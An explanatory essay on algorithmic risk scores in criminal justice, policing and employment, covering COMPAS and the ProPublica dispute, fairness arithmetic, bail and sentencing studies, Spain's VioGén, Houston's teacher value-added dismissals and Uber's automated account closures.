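Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he was taking college classes in prison, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had gone a decade without a disciplinary offence. The parole board still refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" as a significant concern.

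New York's version of COMPAS counted prison misconduct twice, through the official disciplinary record and through question 19, which asked the staff member filling in the form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's assessor had answered yes. Rodríguez noticed that some men with recent violence on their records had low misconduct scores because their assessors had answered no.

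Rodríguez's answer to question 19 was clearly wrong, but to show that the error mattered, he needed to know how much it affected his score. Other prisoners let him look at their results, and he found a man whose answers matched his own except on question 19. He also learned of a prisoner whose score fell from 8 to 1 after staff changed that answer from yes to no. This evidence was fairly persuasive, but the drop was in another man's score. If Rodríguez had known how the questions were weighted, he could have recalculated his own score in minutes.

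In Loomis, the Wisconsin court thought it important that a defendant could check the answers in his report. Rodríguez's case raises a practical objection to this reasoning, because he found an error in his report but could not prove how it had affected his score. He also had decades of acquaintances to compare himself with, which other prisoners might not have had.

Besides the secrecy, he faced the problem of getting his score corrected. In September 2016 the coordinator responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the old score should not go back to the board. Nobody produced a new score, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he appeared before the board with the same score, and this time the board granted parole. He left prison in mid-May. The second board evidently did not feel bound by the score, so it is harder to be sure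 that the score alone had kept him in prison for the extra months.

Northpointe had a commercial reason for secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published formula. Wexler replies that courts already handle such secrets in business disputes, where a judge can order a company to show them to the other side's experts and punish anyone who leaks them. She adds that HunchLab, which sold software for predicting where crimes would happen, revealed its inputs, shared its models with researchers and stayed in business. Wexler was campaigning for disclosure, and one firm's experience doesn't show that every firm could do the same and survive. But the kind of court order she proposed would have addressed most of Northpointe's concern and given Rodríguez's lawyer a way to test the effect of question 19.

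### ProPublica's figures from Broward County

In 2016 ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Judges there used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. ProPublica kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched public records for their new offences up to April 2016. It counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years of the score, and ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

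To measure errors, ProPublica treated medium and high scores as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It had two years of information on 7,214 people. The base rates in this table come from its counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
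| Share of reoffenders scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

A black defendant who did not reoffend was about twice as likely as a white one to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black people.

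Only about 11% of the people in the analysis of the violence score were later arrested for a violent crime. Because such arrests were so rare, four out of five people with a medium or high violence score had none within two years.

ProPublica also calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to receive a medium or high score, after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. This figure is less reliable than the table because it depends on ProPublica having allowed correctly for each factor. The analysis sorted people into only three age bands, although age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. In a sample of 400 cases, ProPublica also found that it had matched nearly 4% to the wrong records, mostly because of misspelled names and wrong dates of birth.

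### The reply

Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, rejected the charge. *Response to ProPublica*, published on the company's website under its new name, maintains that the scales were "equally accurate for blacks and whites." Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached a similar conclusion in September 2016 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 black and white defendants. They wrote that they were not endorsing COMPAS, or the use of any risk assessment at sentencing, but feared that a faulty study would put policymakers off a tool that could help reduce the prison population.

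They began by asking how well the scores ranked people. Suppose someone picks one defendant at random from those who reoffended and another from those who did not. If the scores were useless, the reoffender would have the higher one half the time. In these data it happened about 70% of the time for black defendants and 69% for white ones. (ProPublica's own version of this test, which also took account of how soon people reoffended, gave a lower figure of about 62% for both.)

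They then asked whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups:

| COMPAS band | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Black and white defendants in the same score band had similar rates of new arrests, especially in the upper bands. When Flores and colleagues predicted new arrests from age, sex and score, adding race did not significantly improve the predictions. By the usual standard for educational and psychological tests, COMPAS was therefore not biased. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but they also had a higher rate of new arrests.

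They were right that ProPublica had read too much into a racial difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000 people. Their objection that Northpointe had developed the scores for people under supervision after conviction was weaker. ProPublica tested the scores on people awaiting trial, which was sensible because Broward County was using them on that group.

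Addressing their complaint about lumping medium and high scores together does not remove the disparity either. When they repeated ProPublica's calculation, they found false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, the rates fell to 14% and 5%, but the black rate was nearly three times the white rate.

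### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were measuring different things. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had a medium or high score. Northpointe and its defenders started with the people who had a given score and asked how many reoffended. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the answers are connected in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

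FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag.

The formula follows from the definitions. A share p of the group reoffends, and the tool flags 1 − FNR of those people, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the false flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the people who do not reoffend. Because the formula is only arithmetic, it applies equally to a secret program, a public checklist or a judge's hunches.

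Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group reoffend, and 30% of the second do. In each group, 60% of the people the tool flags as high risk reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
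| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though nobody programmed the tool to treat the groups differently.

The pattern was similar in Broward County. ProPublica calculated COMPAS's predictive value and the share of reoffenders it missed for all defendants. If both figures had been the same for black and white defendants, the difference in reoffending rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%.

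A county could make the false positive rates equal, for example by setting a different cut-off for each race, but then some other measure of accuracy would differ between the groups. Suppose the tool in the example still misses 40% of reoffenders but now has a false positive rate of 40% in both groups. A flag would then be right 60% of the time in the first group and only 39% in the second. A tool cannot have equal predictive values, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at the same time unless the base rates are equal or it never makes one of the two kinds of mistake.

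So the dispute is about which kind of equality matters. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The measure can behave oddly. If police arrested another 1,000 people from the first group in the example, all of whom had low scores and never reoffended, that group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to about 13%, but the 200 people whom the tool had wrongly flagged would be no better off.

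ProPublica's finding still matters, because the people it counted did not reoffend and a high score could have helped keep them in jail before trial. Both analyses also measured arrests, not crimes, so equal predictive value means less than it appears to. If police are quicker to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will overstate how much more likely black defendants are to offend. Flores and colleagues accepted that the rates reflected the behaviour of the justice system as well as that of the defendants, but the Broward data don't show how much each contributed.

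### Untrained people and a two-factor formula

COMPAS was only modestly accurate at predicting reoffending in Broward County. ProPublica's counts show that its division of defendants into low and higher scores was right for about 65% of them. Someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%.

Julia Dressel, a student at Dartmouth College, and Hany Farid, a computer science professor there, tested whether the software predicted reoffending better than members of the public. In an online survey, they asked people with little or no experience of criminal justice to predict which of the Broward defendants would reoffend. They reported in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than the participants. They also built a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions,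 and it did nearly as well as COMPAS did with its full set of questions.

The comparison with volunteers seems to contradict Meehl, whose studies had mostly favoured formulas over people. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results. But in three other datasets, the algorithms beat the people.

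Lin and colleagues' main criticism was that Dressel and Farid had tested people under conditions that courts rarely offer. They therefore varied whether people received feedback on their accuracy, and examined the effect of different base rates of reoffending. Feedback could help volunteers learn roughly how often people in the group reoffend and adjust their guesses, while a judge may wait years for news of a defendant or never hear any. The base rate in the Broward data could also have helped. About 45% of people reoffended, so a volunteer who expected roughly half to do so would have been close. In a group where only 10% reoffend, the same expectation would produce many false alarms.

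The two-factor formula is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with Meehl because it is also a formula. Abrahamson's opinion in Loomis had already cited a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. These results suggest that courts could have most of the accuracy without the secrecy. A defendant could check his age and convictions and calculate the score himself, and staff would not need to judge whether he appeared to have disciplinary issues. But a short formula would not remove the racial disparity, because Chouldechova's arithmetic also applies to it, and a person's number of convictions partly reflects how closely police have watched him.

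### COMPAS since the dispute

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case in October 2016. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the justices asked for the federal government's view the following March. They declined the case later in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The Wisconsin ruling therefore stood, and judges there could keep using COMPAS within the limits it set. The refusal created no rule for other states and left open whether the federal Constitution allows a sentence based partly on a secret calculation.

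American courts still use COMPAS, but states and counties choose their own tools, and there is no simple count of how many have kept it. Researchers took up the dispute faster than lawmakers did. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the Broward investigation with helping to spur research on fairness in algorithms, and the data ProPublica published have become a standard test for new methods. Most of that work concerns the scores themselves, but a score affects a defendant only through how a judge uses it. The American Judges Association's *Should Judges Be More Cautious About Risk Assessment Instruments?* (2018) criticized some judges for applying the tools so rigidly that they had become "a substitute for judgment."

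## What judges and officials do with risk scores, 2011 to 2026

The judges the association criticised may not be typical. In field studies of American courts, researchers have found that many judges override risk scores, meaning they depart from what the score recommends. Most of the evidence comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a person must pay money to leave jail before trial.

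### Kentucky's recommendation to release

By early 2011, court officers in Kentucky were scoring defendants with a checklist, mostly about their criminal history. They could tell the judge over the telephone whether the total meant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24). In June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Legislators were reacting to a large rise in incarceration.

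Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared decisions before and after the law. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the law had an effect at first, especially for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges went back to their old habits. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stressed that the effects of such tools depend heavily on how judges use them.

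A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the law ran to about 150 pages and also told police to stop making arrests for some minor offences. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) therefore leaves out those offences and uses high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as a comparison group. The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

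That is an increase of about half, so the recommendation clearly influenced judges. But they still demanded money or refused release in more than half the cases where the law recommended otherwise. The rise in actual releases was probably smaller, because some defendants who have to post money can pay and are released anyway.

### Information or protection from blame

Albright wanted to know why the recommendation had any effect. Officers calculated the risk levels the same way before and after the law, and judges could already ask for them. If the recommendation only gave judges information, it should have changed very little.

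Albright estimated that judges had discussed the risk level in about 80% of cases before this became compulsory. After adjusting for this, Albright still found that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. It also raised the rate by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people accused of misdemeanours (minor crimes) who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that these people were low risk.

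Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public sees a mistake. If she sets bail that the person can't pay, nobody ever learns whether he would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge therefore sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

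Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if the judge releases him without money bail, and she gives the blame she would face for it a weight of 10. Her expected blame from releasing him is 20% of 10, or 2. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, and she gives that outcome a weight of 3, the expected harm from setting bail is 1.5. That is lower, so she sets bail. Now suppose a recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, which reduces its weight to 6. Her expected blame falls to 1.2, and she releases him, although she has learned nothing new about him.

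The Kentucky results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature, or because the law changed their view of what was fair. The cut-off was also a political choice. A recommendation that matched judges' existing habits would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points, but legislators chose to cover everyone with fewer than 14, about 90% of cases, so judges who followed it were deferring to legislators at least as much as to software.

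In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) reported that black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more black defendants were less likely to change their decisions. A uniform rule therefore widened a racial gap, even though individual judges may have treated black and white defendants in their own courtrooms alike. Albright's 2025 version leaves this analysis out of its main text, so it deserves less confidence than the overall result.

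### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of felonies. According to Bacon in *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, the state introduced it in 2001 to find the people least likely to reoffend, so that judges could give them shorter jail sentences, probation or treatment.

Judges did use the risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that after its adoption, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but these changes offset each other. The state had told judges that the score was meant to reduce the prison population, but there was no net fall in incarceration, according to the abstract of Stevenson's lecture *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). Stevenson and Doleac also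 found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) observed that judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways, which suggested that they had aims besides predicting reoffending. Youth is a likely example. Young people reoffend more often, so a formula may count youth against a defendant, while a judge may think a young person less to blame. A judge who overrides the score for that reason is making a judgment about blame rather than a forecasting error. But the researchers also documented racial disparities in how judges applied the scores, which are much harder to justify by any legitimate aim of sentencing.

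### The outcomes nobody sees

The tools may have disappointed because judges relied on them too little. To test this, researchers need to know what would have happened if judges had followed the scores, but the records don't show how defendants kept in jail would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge jails 20 of 100 defendants, and police later arrest 16 of the 80 she released. The records show those 16 mistakes, but not how many, if any, of the 20 in jail would have offended had they been released. So if a program would have released ten of those 20, no one can check that choice against the records.

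Researchers can get around part of this problem in courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter colleague releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants behaved. They use the program to pick the ten riskiest of the 90 to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. If fewer of the program's 80 offended, its selections were better than the stricter judge's. Researchers still can't tell how the ten people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail would have behaved.

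Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used such differences between judges to study bail in New York. According to Albright's summary, they estimated that letting a predictive algorithm make the decisions could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. The study applies Meehl's argument for formulas to a current policy, and the potential benefit is very large. However, the estimate comes from a simulation, and no court has tested it by letting the algorithm decide.

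Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm's recommendations. A judge may override because she wants to release fewer people, which is a policy preference rather than a mistake about a particular person. To account for this, they compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same rate. Most judges did worse than the algorithm, though a minority did better. Judges also became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

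These two studies are the best evidence against the assumption that human review makes software safer. If most overrides make forecasts worse, a court that encourages judges to override risk scores could jail more harmless people and release more dangerous ones.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a contrasting result. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A further formula turns these scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit).

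For 30 months from 2017 to 2019, judges saw the PSA in only some cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, which made the choice essentially random. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

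Randomisation solves much of the problem of missing outcomes. Take two invented groups of 1,000 cases:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 250 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would commit no crime if everyone received a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the score, the judge wrongly imposed cash bail on N − 600 people and wrongly gave signature bonds to 150, so she made N − 450 mistakes. With the score she made N − 490, which is 40 fewer whatever N is.

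Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this reasoning on interim data from the trial. The last row in this table comes from adding up their counts:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
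| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the formula's recommendation increased judges' agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. When the formula called for cash bail, judges imposed it 52% of the time if they could see the recommendation and 43% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing the recommendation also made judges slightly more willing to give a signature bond when the formula recommended one, so the total amount of cash bail hardly changed.

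The PSA did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. Following it automatically would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges, at least for predicting missed court dates and violent crime. This is mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have done neither. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, which did worse than the judges.

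This finding and Kleinberg's can both be true because the studies compared different things. Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether judges or a formula better ranked defendants from safest to most dangerous. The Dane County analysis counted mistakes in final recommendations, and the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. A formula that ranks people well will still produce many false positives if officials set its cut-off too low. A county could keep the scores and change the cut-off, as Kentucky's legislators did when they decided whom judges should release.

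The trial covered one county, and cash bail does not always lead to jail, since some people pay it. The result may also depend on how readily the particular judges respond to scores, so *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond in different ways. More evidence is coming from another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah (*Triage Score*, 2026). That trial recorded all the information available to the judge, which should make it easier to work out why she departed from a recommendation.

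### VioGén and the women it scored as low risk

Spanish police appear to override risk ratings much less often. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, officers fill in a questionnaire about matters such as money problems and controlling behaviour. VioGén, a program the Interior Ministry has used since 2007, then rates the danger of further violence as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The rating helps determine how much protection the police give her.

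Officers may raise the rating if they think it is too low, but officials told the New York Times that police accept it about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, The Star's syndicated copy of the Times investigation, 2024).

Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her as low risk, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released from custody the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and then killed himself, according to Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). In another case, a judge refused Escarraman a restraining order, citing her VioGén rating and her husband's clean criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her in front of their children. Because the rating had influenced the judge as well as the police, Escarraman did not get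 an independent second assessment.

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the victims had been rated as negligible or low risk. Among all the women assessed, about 8% of those rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk later reported further harm.

Of the 98 women killed, 55 had low ratings, but so did most of the women VioGén assessed, so the figure doesn't show that the program is worse than chance. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, reports that only 3% of women were rated medium or above. If the other 43 victims were all in that group, its members were about 25 times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings. The 3% may be too low, since Eticas also reports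 that one woman in seven received police protection in 2021. If one in seven were rated medium or above, the ratio would still be nearly five. These rough calculations use figures from different years, but they suggest that VioGén can distinguish greater danger from less. However, officers may take a low rating to mean that a woman is safe.

VioGén has a similar problem with missing outcomes. If police protect a woman rated high-risk and her partner leaves her alone, nobody can tell whether the protection worked or the rating was too high.

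The 95% acceptance rate does not by itself show that police defer to VioGén. Judges in Dane County reached the same answer as the PSA in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it, and Spain has no comparable figure for officers working without VioGén. However, AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers had training in violence against women and that some relied on the program blindly. An officer without training has little basis for deciding that a rating is too low.

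The view that women would be worse off without VioGén is almost universal in Spain, even among its critics, according to AlgorithmWatch. Professor Juan José López-Ossorio told ABC News that the program and the institutions around it must keep improving because a woman's risk changes over time. That is a fair point about Hemid's case, in which seven weeks passed between the rating and the killing. Published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, but The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes criticism that the researchers work on the tool with the government. The ministry could have answered this criticism by accepting an outside audit. Eticas offered to do one confidentially and free of charge in 2018, but the ministry did not approve the proposal, the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports.

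### When people follow a score

Heavy workloads probably make officials more likely to defer to risk scores. Spanish police had about 92,000 cases to manage, and rating more women as higher risk would have required more officers to protect them. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because Kentucky's judges also decided in a few minutes and still overrode most recommendations to release defendants.

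Judges could easily override the recommendation by giving the officer on the telephone a reason as short as "flight risk." Overriding also protected the judge, since a defendant in jail can't commit a crime that ends up in the news. Kentucky's law had made leniency less risky for judges, but setting bail was still safer for them.

Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a press account of the interviews, judges often deferred to the scores when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, and they saw little risk to their reputations in those cases. If that is common, an average rate of agreement won't show how much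 judges' use of scores varies by type of case, because the same judge may follow the score in a drug case and ignore it in an assault case.

Fear of blame can also push officials to follow a harsh recommendation. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics said the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Fear of blame may be one reason Dane County's judges imposed cash bail more often when they could see that the PSA recommended it. Yet even then they chose the more lenient option in almost half of those cases, which suggests that judges who also have a police report and their own view of the case do not always make the safest choice for their careers.

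None of these studies varied workload, blame or effort on its own, so they can't show how much each one matters. A court could test the effect of effort fairly easily by requiring a written reason for an override in a random half of its cases.

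## Software that rates, dismisses and screens workers, 2010 to 2026

Houston's school principals had less freedom to ignore a score than Kentucky's judges had. In 2012 the Houston Independent School District set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers its software rated ineffective, and it assessed principals partly on whether it met that goal. A teacher could dispute her dismissal at a hearing, but nobody in the district could show her how the software had calculated her score.

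### How a value-added model rates a teacher

A value-added model estimates how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test scores. Comparing final scores alone would be unfair, because a teacher whose pupils arrived well ahead would look good whatever she did. The model therefore predicts how each pupil should do, mainly from earlier results, and credits or blames the teacher for the difference. In its simplest form:

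estimated effect = average of (actual score − predicted score) across the teacher's pupils

Houston licensed EVAAS (Educational Value-Added Assessment System), a model from the software company SAS, and began using it in the 2011–12 school year. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. SAS then calculated an index by dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to push an estimate from the true value. An index between −1 and 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average, and one below −2 meant "well below".

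An estimate of this kind can change from year to year even if the teaching stays the same. Suppose pupils' scores typically miss the prediction by 10 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher, such as illness or lucky guesses. In a class of 25, the standard error is 10/√25, or 2 points. An average teacher would fall outside the "no detectable difference" band about one year in three. Among 1,000 such teachers, about 23 would fall below −2 in any year by chance. A weaker teacher whose true index was −1.5 would fall below −2 in about three years out of ten and get a better rating in the other seven.

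Using several years of results reduces this noise but does not correct a model that is unfair to some classes every year. Education Week (2017) reports that Houston's approach put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores. Pupils who already answer nearly every question correctly have little room to improve on the test.

### The evidence for value-added scores

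The best-known defence of these models comes from two 2014 papers by the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, who linked school and tax records for more than a million children. They found that pupils of teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. They estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime earnings by about $250,000 in present value. They also found that when a high-scoring teacher moved to a new school or grade, test results there tended to rise roughly as predicted, which suggests that her score did not just reflect which pupils she taught.

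Friedman testified for the Houston district. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, has disputed the evidence from teachers' moves. Even if Chetty and his co-authors are right that the scores are informative on average, many individual ratings could still be wrong. The teachers they studied also did not risk losing their jobs over the scores. Once a school dismisses people over test results, some teachers will concentrate on the test, and a high score may be weaker evidence that they teach well.

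The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that value-added models generally measure correlation, not causation, and that anyone using the estimates should report how precise they are. It noted that most studies attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. The economists' finding is consistent with this, because $250,000 across a class of 25 is $10,000 per pupil over a lifetime. Small effects on each child can add up to enough to make teaching important, but they are hard to measure accurately for one teacher.

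### Dismissals in Houston

In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its official reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. Pupils' results, measured by EVAAS where possible, counted for half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30% the following year. The district aimed to remove 85% of low-scoring teachers, but only about 20%, 24% and 25% of them left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

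The district maintained that it dismissed nobody solely because of a score, but the court thought the record indicated otherwise. The president of the Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, identified 12 members who had lost long-term contracts over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without dismissal proceedings. The district had also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to remove for poor performance and a lack of pupil progress. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, claims that Houston dismissed 221 teachers in one year over their scores, but she campaigns against these models and the court's opinion gives no such total.

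Supervisors also watched lessons and rated the teaching, which could have been an independent check on the software. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors match those ratings to the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the court found enough evidence on each side to leave the question open. If the allegation was true, a teacher with a wrong score would also have received a wrong rating from her supervisor.

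### What the court decided in 2017

The union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. On 4 May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that their main claim could go to trial. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process, and a teacher's contract gives her a property interest in her job. The teachers argued that a hearing was not a fair procedure if they could not check the evidence against them.

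Smith agreed, largely because of the district's own admissions. SAS treated its program as a trade secret and would not show it to the district. The district never checked the scores or hired anyone to check them. Rothstein could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would have had. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate one person's score after finding a mistake, because rerunning the whole analysis would mean paying SAS and might change everyone else's scores. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her score without the data behind all the others.

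Smith relied on a 1982 case in which an appeal court overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers. A laboratory had reported cocaine in their urine, but the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because scientists largely agree on how to detect cocaine but still disagree about how to measure good teaching. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, writing that if a public employer could not use a secret formula fairly, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets protected.

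The court rejected the teachers' other three claims:

- They argued that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The law requires very little here, and Rothstein had accepted that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools".
- They argued that the system was too vague to tell them how to do better. Smith replied that they knew a low score could cost them their jobs, and that a rule can be clear even if it is unfair or prone to error.
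- They argued that aligning supervisors' ratings with EVAAS denied them equal treatment. Smith did not think this practice classified teachers in the way such a claim requires.

On the first claim, Smith cited a Tennessee ruling about another SAS model. The judge had reasoned that a civil trial needs only 51% confidence, so a 68% confidence level was good enough for a rating. This confuses a confidence level with the chance that a particular low-rated teacher is a poor one. A confidence level is how often a method's range of estimates will contain the true value. The chance that the teacher is a poor one also depends on how common poor teachers are.

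Smith did not find that any teacher's score was wrong, and the district settled in October 2017 without a trial. The union's press release, reproduced by Ravitch (2017), says the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The settlement changed little immediately, because the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

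### Uber's fraud checks and the reviewers in Kraków

Houston's teachers had a right to a hearing, but Uber told some drivers in a message that it had closed their accounts for fraud, and gave them no chance to answer. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from the company had spoken to them. A group of London drivers, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued Uber and a rival, Ola, in Amsterdam for access to the data and reasoning behind decisions about them, including Uber's decisions to close accounts.

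European data-protection law gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, so these cases depended largely on whether a person had really been involved. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud and sent alerts to a specialist team in Kraków, Poland. Uber said the team investigated each case and closed an account only if two employees agreed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* reports that the court accepted this in 2021 as meaningful human involvement. In the Ola case, the same court ordered the company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

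On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding about Uber's reviewers, holding that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

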